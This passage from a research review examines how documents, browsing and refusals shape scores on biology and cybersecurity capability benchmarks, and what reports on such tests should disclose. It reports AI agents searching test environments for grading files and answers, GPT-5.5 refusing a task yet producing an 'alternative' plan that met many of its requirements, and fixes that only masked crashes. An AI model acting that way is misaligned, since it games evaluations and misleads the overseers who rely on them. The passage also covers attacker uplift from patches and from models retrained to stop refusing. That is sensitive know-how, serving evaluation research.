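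These scores may understate or overstate how much a model would help in practice. The test asks for one answer, but a technician with a failed experiment could benefit from three suggestions if one of them were right. The question also makes the task easier by telling the model that the protocol contains an error and what result it produced. In a real laboratory, the protocol may be fine and the fault may lie in how someone carried it out, which reading alone would not reveal.

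### Refusals counted as failures

The independent re-run shows how much refusals can distort the score on a small test. The cloning set has 14 tasks, each of which asks for a complete plan for joining pieces of DNA, and a program checks the result. GPT-5.2 passed four (28.6%) in both the original run and the re-run. In the re-run, the model declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, although the set was written to measure ordinary research skills. The scoring counted each refusal as a failure.

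If the model declined six tasks, it attempted eight and completed half of them. Its ability could therefore be closer to 50% than to 28.6%, and it would be 71% if the model could have completed every task it declined. This difference is crucial to an inability argument because a user might get past a refusal by rephrasing the request or use a similar model that refuses less.

The score is also unstable because there are so few tasks. Each is worth about seven points, and the standard error in the re-run was 12.5 points. One copy of the leaderboard from Edison Scientific puts Gemini 3 Pro first on cloning with 42.9% (six tasks), while another puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 35.7% (five tasks).

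Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Inspect Evals used to mark written answers, also refused to mark nine of the 168 answers to questions about the text of papers. GPT-5.2 scored 79.9% in the re-run, which excluded these nine answers. It would have scored 75.6% if they had been counted as wrong, as the refusals on cloning were.

### Agents with software and documentation

Other tests give the model a working environment as well as something to read. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as *agents*, which could run programs and check results over many steps. The first task was to design DNA fragments that fit together in a standard laboratory procedure. The second was to write a script for a robot to carry out that procedure, with web search and a simulator available. The third was a biosecurity-related design problem with no published protocol.

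The agents did very well on the first two tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot script. The agents did worst on the third task. Liu and colleagues infer that models can apply established methods at the level of a human expert but are weaker when a problem requires a new idea.

Biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the three tasks without AI help. Their mean scores were 33% on fragment design, 20% on the robot script and 22% on the unpublished problem. The last two were about equally hard for people, so the third task's lack of documentation is a plausible reason that models scored so differently on them, although with only three tasks, the third might have been harder for some other reason. The comparison is also weaker because three of the strongest models refused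 the third task every time, so its results come from a different group of models.

Liu and colleagues corrected their scores for refusals instead of counting them as failures. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design therefore covers only the attempts it made. It refused more than half, so counting refusals as failures would have put its score below 50%. The corrected score better measures what the model can do, but an ordinary user would get results closer to the uncorrected score.

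Every version of the robot task allowed web access, so it is impossible to tell how much the models looked up and how much they remembered. In a small laboratory check, an older model, o4-mini-high, was given a manufacturer's instructions for a DNA assembly kit and photographs of the robot's work surface. A human assistant told it where the liquids were and passed on any error messages. The model's scripts correctly assembled a standard piece of laboratory DNA in all three runs, a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had not always tested its scripts thoroughly in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the script ran. The feedback may have helped as much as the instructions.

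Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, supplied larger reference sets. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code repositories of two biological design tools and asked them to carry out basic operations. A repository contains a program's code, its documentation and often some data. For EVEscape, which scores mutations in viral proteins, agents also received the paper that introduced the tool. The researchers removed the relevant results tables from the repository and the paper, then asked agents to regenerate one of the tables and calculate a total from it, correct to within 0.01.

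The other tool, ESM3, proposes new protein sequences. In one version of the task, agents used it to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that laboratories use as a marker. The repository included a tutorial on designing such a protein through an online service, and agents had to adapt it to a local copy of the tool. Success on this version might therefore depend heavily on the tutorial. The scoring checked whether the agent followed sensible steps, and nobody tested whether the new proteins would work.

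Agents could often operate both tools, but most were not fully consistent. Many failures came from mishandling data or from working unattended for a long time. On EVEscape, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely got far enough for their runs to be informative, because their own refusals or a content filter stopped them. Lee and colleagues report these blocked attempts separately from failed ones, which avoids the problem with the cloning scores.

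More reference material didn't always help. The agents had web search, but Lee and colleagues judged that it had an extremely minor effect, since the repositories already held the most relevant information and anything further could be distracting. They also varied how much biological detail the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. Extra detail generally improved results for green fluorescent protein. For a second, more complex protein, many models appeared to do worse with it, probably because it had nothing to do with the mistakes they were making, such as repeatedly loading the wrong file.

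### What ordinary research tasks reveal about misuse

A model that does well on ordinary protocols can read technical biology and apply it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept most of their reading ability even on a topic largely missing from their training data, which suggests that this ability extends to dangerous subjects. A developer whose model does well on ProtocolQA2 would therefore need something else, such as a tested safeguard, to support a claim that the model couldn't explain a dangerous protocol to someone who already had one.

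Low scores are harder to use as evidence of safety, since a user may be able to supply the missing paper or get past a refusal. The best evidence that a model lacks a capability would be a low score when it had the document and attempted every task. Even then, the tasks must be no harder than the real steps they represent. For example, GPT-5.2 misreads many charts, but this would not stop someone whose instructions are in plain text.

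None of these tests measures uplift. ProtocolQA2 doesn't compare the model's help with what a person could work out from the same protocol, a textbook and a search engine. ABC-Bench compares the AI with people, but they were experts working without it. Laurent and colleagues also acknowledge that LABBench2 leaves out laboratory work and the repeated attempts, over days or weeks, that real research requires. An agent that writes a better robot script than an expert might greatly help a novice, or the novice might still be unable to prepare the samples.

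## Cyber tests that add information one step at a time

LABBench2 gives a model the same document in different ways. Some cybersecurity benchmarks instead supply material in instalments, each more revealing than the last, and measure success after each one. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects.

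An agent gets a copy of the program from before the fix and has to produce an input, such as a damaged image file, that makes the program crash. A checker runs the input on the old and fixed versions. The input passes if it crashes only the old version, which suggests that it triggered the flaw the developers repaired. A crash shows that the flaw exists, but CyberGym doesn't test whether the agent can turn it into a working attack.

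As an analogy, suppose a very long cookbook contains a cake recipe that multiplies the batter by the number of guests but never checks the size of the tin. The solver has to write an order that causes a spill with this edition but not with the corrected one. An order for 40 guests would work, but the solver first has to notice the missing check.

### Four levels of material

Each CyberGym level includes everything from the levels before it.

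| Level | Material added | In the cookbook | Real situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code | The old edition | Searching for an unknown flaw |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw | A note that the cake recipe ignores the size of the tin | Working from a published advisory or a bug report |
| 2 | The crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed | The page and step at which the batter spilled | Working from a full crash report |
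| 3 | The patch and the fixed code | The corrected edition, with the new line marked | Studying a released fix that many users have not yet installed |

Level 0 is the nearest equivalent to a closed-book test, because the code it supplies is what the model has to examine and doesn't describe the flaw. Strictly, none of these tests is closed-book, since even level 0 supplies the code.

The description mainly reduces how much code the agent has to search. The median program has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and usually give the approximate location, type and cause of the flaw. The crash trace replaces the approximate location with exact functions and line numbers. The patch, which typically changes seven lines in one file, also reveals which check was missing. At every level, the agent still has to construct an input that reaches the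 faulty code.

Wang and colleagues compared the levels using GPT-4.1 in an agent program called OpenHands. The agent succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. They chart the results for the two higher levels and conclude that supplying the crash trace and the patch raises the success rate well above that of level 1.

The level 0 score understates how well an agent can find flaws. An agent given no description may crash the program through a flaw other than the target. If the developers' patch didn't fix that flaw too, the patched version also crashes and the input fails the test. To see what agents could find without a set target, Wang and colleagues ran two models under level 0 conditions on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. The models could not have learned about these flaws in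 training.

Memory could matter more for the 1,507 old flaws, since descriptions and fixes for many of them were public before the models were trained. At level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 5.6% of those disclosed afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the later group has only 142 flaws, and three other models showed no such drop. GPT-4.1 succeeded on five of the later flaws without the description and eight with it, so the benefit of the description is uncertain for flaws the model had not seen.

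### Descriptions of known flaws, from GPT-4 to 2026

The earlier *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) compared only two conditions, testing agents with and without the published descriptions of known flaws. A "one-day" flaw is already public, but some users haven't yet patched it. GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws and all eight open models exploited none, according to the summary in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026).

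Open models have since improved a great deal. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested twelve configurations of Qwen models, each able to run on a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1, with three attempts per task. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs, and the best configurations succeeded in 21. Success required only a crash, not a complete attack, so the results don't show that such models would now pass the 2024 test.

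In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and correctly explained its flaw. The failed runs went wrong at the next step, turning that explanation into a working input, so more detail about the flaw's location would probably have helped them very little.

Larger models now solve much more of the benchmark at level 1. In 2025, Wang and colleagues' best result was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports 85.3% for GLM-5.3 on the full set. Some of the increase may come from different run limits, since GLM-5.3 had up to four hours per task and Wang and colleagues limited their agents to 100 steps. Because GLM-5.3 already scores this high at level 1, supplying the crash trace and the patch can add at most about 15 points, and most of the room for measuring progress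 is at level 0.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with something close to level 2 material. Given crash diagnostics, GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of 209 disclosed flaws. There was no matching run without the diagnostics, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

The same researchers did vary the information for flaws in five software environments that had no public advisory or fix. Telling the agents where in the code to look raised their average repair scores in three environments, by 0.11 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two, the average repair score was zero, evidently because the agents still couldn't write the repair once they knew where to look.

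### When the description doesn't match the flaw

Comparisons between CyberGym's levels assume that the supplied materials concern the flaw the checker tests for. Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks, taking the flaw behind the original crash report as the intended target and comparing everything else with it. They found some inconsistency in 338 tasks (22.4%).

In the largest group, 205 tasks, the "fixed" version still contains a flaw that fits the description, because the patch corrected the flaw in one place but left the same flaw in another. An input that triggers the remaining flaw crashes both versions, so the checker rejects it even though the solver has followed the description. In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one that caused the recorded crash.

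Ding and Wu then checked which flaw each of GLM-5.3's inputs had triggered. The last column below counts only the passes that triggered the intended flaw.

| Condition of the materials | Tasks | Passed | Passed and hit the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Fixed version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
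| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the patch is unrelated | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

The errors push the score in both directions. Tasks with faulty materials have lower pass rates, but the checker also accepts some inputs that trigger the wrong flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 86.3% on sound tasks under the stricter rule, one point above its original score, so the two effects nearly cancel in this run, though they might not for another model. The groups may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the mismatches.

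This problem can occur even when the materials are sound. Of the 1,052 passes on tasks with no mismatch, 39 triggered a different flaw, usually a sign that the fixed version included an unrelated repair. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Triggering the wrong flaw is poor evidence that a model can work from a description, but it still shows that the model can find and trigger a real flaw, so it gives little support to an argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

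A wrong description can mislead an agent from level 1 onwards, but a wrong patch can do so only at level 3. At level 2, the agent receives the genuine crash report and may detect that the description doesn't fit it. Some of the improvement from level 1 to level 2 could therefore come from correcting a bad description. This could matter for a model like GPT-4.1, which solved only 9.4% of the tasks at level 1, because the description is wrong in about 8% of the tasks.

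These figures are provisional. A language model did most of the audit, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which its two rounds disagreed. Reviewers then checked 90 of the other tasks without seeing the labels, and changed two of the labels. The judgements about which flaw each input triggered cover a single run of one model, and nobody has independently validated them.

### Separate steps for websites and networks

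CyberGym gives the agent the program's code, which someone attacking a website or a company network often lacks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of levels to these two settings. Its web tasks contain 110 flaws in 15 real applications, and its network tasks use eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys.

For websites, an agent at level 0 gets only the address of the application. Level 1 adds the addresses of the pages that contain flaws, and level 2 adds the type of flaw on each page. For networks, an agent at level 0 gets only the entry point. Level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds the known weaknesses of particular machines.

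The table gives the average success rate over three attempts, rounded to whole percentages. The last row averages the six systems.

| Model | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 32% | 33% | 32% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 21% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 30% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12% | 22% | 20% | 13% | 13% | 18% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 15% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 15% |
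| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 15% | 21% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Average | 10% | 19% | 20% | 15% | 14% | 23% |

On websites, almost all of the improvement came from telling the agents which pages had flaws. The agents tended to stay on the obvious pages and miss those that appear only after several steps, such as logging in and placing an order. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page but only 11% of those six steps away. Once an agent had the right page, naming the type of flaw made little difference on average, although it clearly helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

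On networks, the map made no difference on average, but the list of weaknesses raised the success rate by nine points. Liu, Dai and colleagues suggest that a map doesn't help much because the agent must still work out which machines are vulnerable and link several steps together. In one failed case, agents gained access to a company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically for the information they needed for the next step. A network can thus contain its own reference material, and an agent may fail because it doesn't recognise that material as useful.

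Small differences in the table are unreliable, because the same agent often found different flaws from one attempt to the next. At web level 0, GPT-5.5 found 16% of the flaws in an average attempt and 28% in at least one of three attempts. The network results for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts that the model refused to continue, so the map may not have caused its apparent drop at level 1.

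### Receiving the crash and having to produce it

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the original benchmark to include repairs. In the patch-only condition, an agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, along with the resulting crash log, and must write a fix. In the end-to-end condition, it receives only the code and the tools to build the program, and must find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write the fix.

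The end-to-end score has four stages, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next:

1. The agent's input crashes the program.
2. Its fix stops that crash.
3. The repaired program still passes the developers' own tests.
4. The fix also stops the crash caused by the original input, which indicates that the agent found the same flaw as in the records.

Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 82.3% of the flaws in the patch-only condition and completed all four stages for 7.6%. This gap exaggerates the value of the supplied material, because an agent that finds and repairs a different real flaw fails stage 4. Shi and colleagues count that result as a valid success and use stage 4 only for diagnosis, so by their standard the end-to-end figure is the 19.2% that passed stage 3.

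The spending limit of $10 per task also lowered the end-to-end score. Claude Opus 4.5 was expensive to run, and more than half of its runs reached the limit before finishing. Without the limit, it passed stage 3 on 34.1% of the tasks. Part of the remaining gap between 34.1% and 82.3% reflects the work required, because an agent in the patch-only condition doesn't have to produce an input.

The next table includes newer models. Those in the first two rows attempted 615 tasks, and the rest attempted an expanded set of 920. All had the $10 limit except where marked.

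| Model | Fix, given the input and log | Own input causes a crash (stage 1) | Valid fix for any flaw (stage 3) | Fix for the recorded flaw (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

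Dividing stage 3 by stage 1 gives the share of crashes triggered by the agent that it went on to repair. For Claude Opus 4.5 this is 19.2/24.9, or 77%, close to the 82.3% it repaired when the crash was supplied. It was therefore almost as good at repairing flaws it had found itself, and nearly all of its difficulty was in finding and triggering them. The comparison slightly favors the agent, since the flaws it can find are probably easier to repair than average.

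Newer models gain much less from having the crash supplied. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4, the patch-only score rose by 29 points and the stage 3 score by 45, so the gap between the two scores shrank from 38 points to 21. The set of tasks also changed, which may explain part of this. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the gap measured for an older model would underestimate how well a current model can do without the supplied material.

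The crash log can also make a repair look better than it is. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the successful fixes blocked the crash at the place named in the log without fixing the underlying fault. This resembles answer leakage, because the agent can pass by acting on the location it was given without understanding the cause.

### Which step, and which level

The main finding of *AgentCyberRange* is that agents lacked different information in the two settings. On websites they mostly needed to know where to look, while on networks a map did not help until they also knew the weaknesses of particular machines. A test with only levels 0 and 2 would have missed this difference. Between those levels, the average score rises by 10 points on websites and eight on networks, so more information would seem to help about equally in both settings.

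Intermediate levels can also show which published information would help an attacker most. If a model does badly with an advisory but well with a patch, the riskiest time is after a developer releases a fix and before users install it. If it does almost as well with the code alone, withholding the details of a flaw gives little protection against someone using that model.

However, the gain at each step depends on the order in which the evaluator supplies the material. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent finds 10% of flaws with no hints, 12% with only the location, 12% with only the type of flaw and 50% with both. Whichever hint comes first seems to add two percentage points, and the second seems to add 38. A single sequence of levels can't show that neither hint helps much without the other. To show that, an evaluator would have to test each hint separately as well as both together,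 which none of these benchmarks does.

Evaluators also disagree about which level should be standard. Wang and colleagues made level 1 their main test because public reports often describe a flaw in words without supplying an input that triggers it. García-Carrasco and colleagues call it the most realistic of the four, since a developer who receives a bug report has the code and a description but must work out the triggering input. They rejected levels 2 and 3 because the crash trace and the patch reveal parts of the solution. Liu, Dai and colleagues instead report their main results at level 0, where the agent starts as an outsider with only an address.

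The argument for level 1 fits a developer better than an attacker. Once a fix for an open-source program is public, attackers can read it, and Wang and colleagues note that they routinely study patches to work out the flaws behind them. A patch may leak part of the answer, but real attackers have that help too. Level 3 is therefore the more realistic test of misuse for flaws that have a public fix that is not yet installed everywhere, and a level 1 score may understate what an attacker could do with the model.

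## What developers and outside testers report

Readers of a risk assessment need to know what the model could consult during each test, and recent assessments by developers and outside testers differ widely on this. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* informed its decision to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and retrain). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* also cover open-weight models. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and covers a later OpenAI model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

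The table lists some of their tests. The last column shows whether there is also a score for the same task without the material.

| Report | Date | Task | Material or browsing allowed | Sources blocked | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* | August 2025 | Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Web browsing | protocols.io and others | Yes, in a chart |
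| *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* | August 2025 | Hacking puzzles | Web browsing, terminal | Sites with solutions, pages with the answer | The text reports how often browsing helped |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | May 2026 | Questions about research papers (LitQA2) | Search tool holding all the source papers | None needed | Yes, in a chart |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2026 | Four sets of biology questions | None | None needed | Closed-book only |
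| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2026 | A biosecurity-related design task | Web search, databases, software | None stated | No |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | April 2026 (tests) | Nine protein-design tasks | Web search, some specialist software | None stated | No |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Rebuilding a published tool | The paper describing the tool | None stated in the summary | None in the summary |

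### Browsing in OpenAI's study

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI tried to find out how much an attacker could get from one. It assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology tasks. They compared the resulting model with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

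How much a browser could help depended on whether the answers were online. OpenAI blocked protocols.io, a site where scientists share laboratory methods, and certain other sources so that models couldn't look up the protocols on which the ProtocolQA questions were based.

For the yeast item with the altered cooling temperature, the block would hide the original protocol and every other yeast protocol on the site. A real user's model could learn the right temperature from any of those. The user might also have miscopied a public protocol and need the model to compare the two versions. The score with the block probably understates what a model with full web access could do for such a person, but a score without it would be a poor guide to how well the model could help someone whose protocol is unpublished.

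OpenAI's second protocol test, TroubleshootingBench, mostly avoids this problem by using experts' unpublished protocols. Experts who had drawn on a publication had to change several steps significantly. The final set has 52 protocols with three questions each. A model can search for background, but it shouldn't find the original protocol. Another test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people rarely write down. Some of its answers may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, so a browser may not help much.

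The retrained model improved substantially on many of the biology tests. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to the end of refusals and the browsing tool, but doesn't say in its discussion how much each contributed. This matters most on a test of long written answers about biological risk, where the released model scored zero because it refused. The retrained model passed the approximate expert level of 20%, but it could have gained a lot there just by answering. The before-and-after comparison therefore can't measure the closed–open gap, which requires comparing the same model with and without browsing in OpenAI's charts.

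The retrained model still scored below a strong expert (54%) on ProtocolQA, even with a browser and extra training on protocols with planted errors. This is better evidence of a limitation than a closed-book score would be, although the blocked sites weaken it somewhat.

OpenAI didn't retrain the other open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them. As a rough substitute for a DeepSeek model with a browser, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on a DeepSeek model. OpenAI considers gpt-oss without browsing the closest match to the other open models. At least one of them scored at or near the level of that version on most of the biology tests.

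For the cyber tests, OpenAI used puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. People often publish solutions to these puzzles, so the researchers had o3 search for every site that held a solution or the puzzle's source code, and blocked them all. They also blocked pages containing the hidden text or, in most cases, the puzzle's name. They saw no cheating.

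The browser hardly helped on these puzzles. Even after training with it, 74% of the time the model didn't try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Many failures came from mismanaging time or giving up too soon, which a web page would not fix. The block may also have removed useful pages, since a site with solutions to old puzzles can teach general techniques. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Information about the particular target helped, as it did in *AgentCyberRange*.

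### Meta's search tool

For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta ran LitQA2, a set of 199 questions that each usually require a specific research paper. In the closed-book version, the model got only the question. In the open-book version, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that searched a collection containing every source paper. This is easier than searching the web, because the answer is certain to be in the collection, but harder than reading an oracle passage, because the model must still write a good query and use the results.

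The tool raised scores greatly. Of the LAB-Bench tests Meta ran, LitQA2 was the only one on which any model matched human experts. Code World Model did about as well with the tool as Qwen3-Coder, a much larger open model. Meta warns that high-quality tools may hide differences between models that would appear in other settings.

The retrieval formula shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented values, that model A can answer 10% of the questions from memory and model B 30%, and that both answer correctly 90% of the time once they have the right paper. If a very good tool finds the paper 95% of the time for both, their scores are

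A: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

B: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

The 20-point difference has almost disappeared. With a poorer tool that depends more on the model's own searching, A might find the paper 40% of the time and B 70%. Their scores would be 0.42 and 0.72, a larger difference than without any tool.

A good tool makes the test misleading if misusers have only an ordinary search engine, because it hides an important difference between the two models. If misusers have an equally good tool, the two models really are about equally useful to them, at least for questions like these. Meta concluded that its model added little risk because comparable models were already available, and that conclusion is easier to reach when the tool makes all the models score about the same. Running the test both ways, as Meta did, partly guards against this.

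In the open-book version, Meta also added instructions for using the tool and repeated the question after the last call. Wording alone can affect scores. When Meta tried six different system prompts (standing instructions to the model), Code World Model's ProtocolQA score ranged from 48.6% to 53.1%. A gap of four or five points between closed-book and open-book scores could therefore come from the instructions rather than the documents, but the gain on LitQA2 was much too large to explain this way.

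Meta left out tasks that involved images or were too long for its model's context window. This is reasonable for comparing text models, but it excludes open-book tasks based on a long manual or a paper's figures.

On one cyber test, Meta supplied far more help than a browser would provide. It told the agents what types of flaws ten practice machines had and which intermediate steps to complete. Whenever an agent failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result and let it try the next one. None of the four models fully broke into any of the machines, though on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. Failure with this much help is stronger evidence of a limitation than failure without it. But each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes, and the agents had only basic programming tools. Meta says they might do better with better tools, including ones for retrieving information.

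### Beam's questions without tools

Reflection asked Beam its full set of biology knowledge questions three times. Each attempt was a single turn, with no tools, documents or worked examples. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, against 21.1% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 61%, against a reference level of 31% for experts.

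These scores are already strong evidence that Beam has the knowledge tested. Supplying documents would probably raise them and is unlikely to strengthen the case that Beam is incapable. A closed-book test can show that a model is capable, although it is a poor way to show that a model is incapable.

Reflection's argument, however, was about added risk rather than inability. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds nothing material to the risk from comparable open models. That argument relies partly on Beam's rank among those models, and a closed-book ranking may change when every model is given the same papers. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, supplying a passage nearly closed the gap between the two 3-billion-parameter models and reversed their order.

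Something similar could happen on World-Class Biology, a set of advanced questions that often depend on rare knowledge. Beam scored 37.9%, and Kimi K3, the best of the 13 models, scored 47.9%. Supplying the relevant papers might remove Kimi K3's lead if it comes from remembering more obscure facts, but probably not if it comes from better reasoning. Beam can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks, so how well it uses long documents is relevant to its risk.

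Reflection also gave the models two tasks from ABC-Bench. Only the biosecurity-related one included web search, along with databases and specialist software. Beam scored 27.9% on an average attempt and 51.6% when Reflection counted the best of three attempts on each problem. There was no run without web search, so how much searching contributed to either score is unknown. Reflection's review of the logs suggests that Beam mainly struggled to choose and carry out a suitable strategy consistently, so more reading might not have helped much.

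The logs also showed a way that answers could leak. Beam and some of the other models searched the test environment for information about the grading, and on one task Beam looked for files that might hold expected answers. They found nothing useful, but a reference set can include files the evaluator left there by accident. An evaluator who publishes a score from such a task should check what the agent opened, as Reflection did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related behaviour, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded.

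### Static questions and agentic tasks at SecureBio

In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio separated static questions from agentic tasks. The static questions came from the same four tests that Reflection later used. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, almost exactly the same as Beam, but the two scores are not directly comparable because SecureBio used the full test, including questions with images, while Reflection used only text questions from a later edition.

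Test conditions can vary as much as the questions. When OpenAI ran these four tests in 2025, it reported results for DeepSeek both with and without browsing. Reflection allowed no tools. SecureBio lists the tools for its agentic tasks but doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 could search the web while answering the static questions. Scores reported for the same benchmark may therefore include both closed-book and open-book results.

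The agentic tasks included ABLE, which covers nine steps in designing a protein with specialist AI tools. The agent could search the web in all nine. In one step, it has to identify a suitable entry in a public database of protein structures. Searching is part of the skill here, because a closed-book version would mainly test whether the model had memorised a catalogue number. The answer key for another step comes from academic papers, so an agent might find the relevant paper and copy the answer. Someone working on the same well-studied protein could copy it too, but copying wouldn't help with a protein nobody had studied.

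Refusals make the ABLE results hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then carried on with it. In one task it declined in every run, yet in many runs it used web searches to develop an "alternative" plan that met many of the original requirements. Counting those runs as failures would hide this help, and SecureBio's corrected scores also exclude it because they leave out any run with a refusal. The uncorrected score is more informative here because it includes what the model produced after refusing.

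Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. They showed one version two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted them correctly. This was an open-book test with little risk of contamination, but it was only one case. On other occasions, the model drew conclusions that a publication didn't support and kept defending them until an expert pointed out the mistake. A novice reading the same paper might not have noticed, so a user with good documents may still get bad advice about them.

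For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio ran the knowledge questions through Codex, OpenAI's program for running the model as an agent. The model scored 68% on World-Class Biology with Codex and about 68% without it. This could mean tools don't help with such questions, but the published summary doesn't say whether Codex could search the web. SecureBio puts the score about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies roughly 59% for the older model, but the version of GPT-5.5 it tested in April scored 53.2%. A different version or setup could explain the difference.

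ReproBAIT, one of the agentic tests, is more clearly open-book because the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average, so it could turn a technical description into working software. It might also have remembered some of the tools or their code from training. Comparing its scores on tools published before and after its training data ended would help to show how much it relied on memory.

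SecureBio also tested a version of the model without learned refusals. That version set a record on the biosecurity-related design task, while the version intended for release refused outright. A score of zero for the release version would therefore reflect its safeguards rather than its ability.

### What a report would need to disclose

STREAM, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks evaluators to report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how they got the best performance from the model. For an open-book test, this should include the documents supplied, the search tool and any blocked sites. Readers could then tell whether a ProtocolQA score came from a model that could browse most of the web or one that saw only the question.

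Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to draw out a model's capabilities in testing as well as misusers realistically could, and to reflect the tools available in expected use. A closed-book test alone would not meet that aim if the likely misuser could paste in a paper. But giving a model the same web access as a misuser can make a test less valid, since a model taking ProtocolQA may find the answer on protocols.io. Evaluators can allow web access if they use unpublished protocols, as in TroubleshootingBench.

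A model may not use the tools it is given, so besides listing them, reports should say how often the model searched, whether it found the relevant source and how it scored when it did. In OpenAI's hacking puzzles, the model could browse but usually didn't try to, so most of the result came from what it could do without searching. If OpenAI had reported only that browsing was available, a reader might have taken the result as a test of what the model could do with the web.

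For the original GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI showed results at different levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much computation the model spends on an answer. For the August 2026 update, it ran its capability tests at the maximum level. Developers could also show results for different levels of access to reference material, with one score for the question alone, one with a chosen document and one with open web search. Most of the extra work would be preparing the documents and checking the searches for leaked answers.

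## Human studies in which the comparison group also has references

Open-book scores, even when reported for every level of access to documents, don't show how much a model adds to what its user could do with the same documents. As O'Brien and colleagues noted, anyone who can find a text for a model can also read it. Suppose a model with the 200-page teaching manual explains 80% of failed yeast cultures correctly. The model adds little if a beginner with the manual and a free afternoon explains 75%, but it could help a great deal if the beginner explains only 20%.

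Uplift, by contrast, compares two groups of people:

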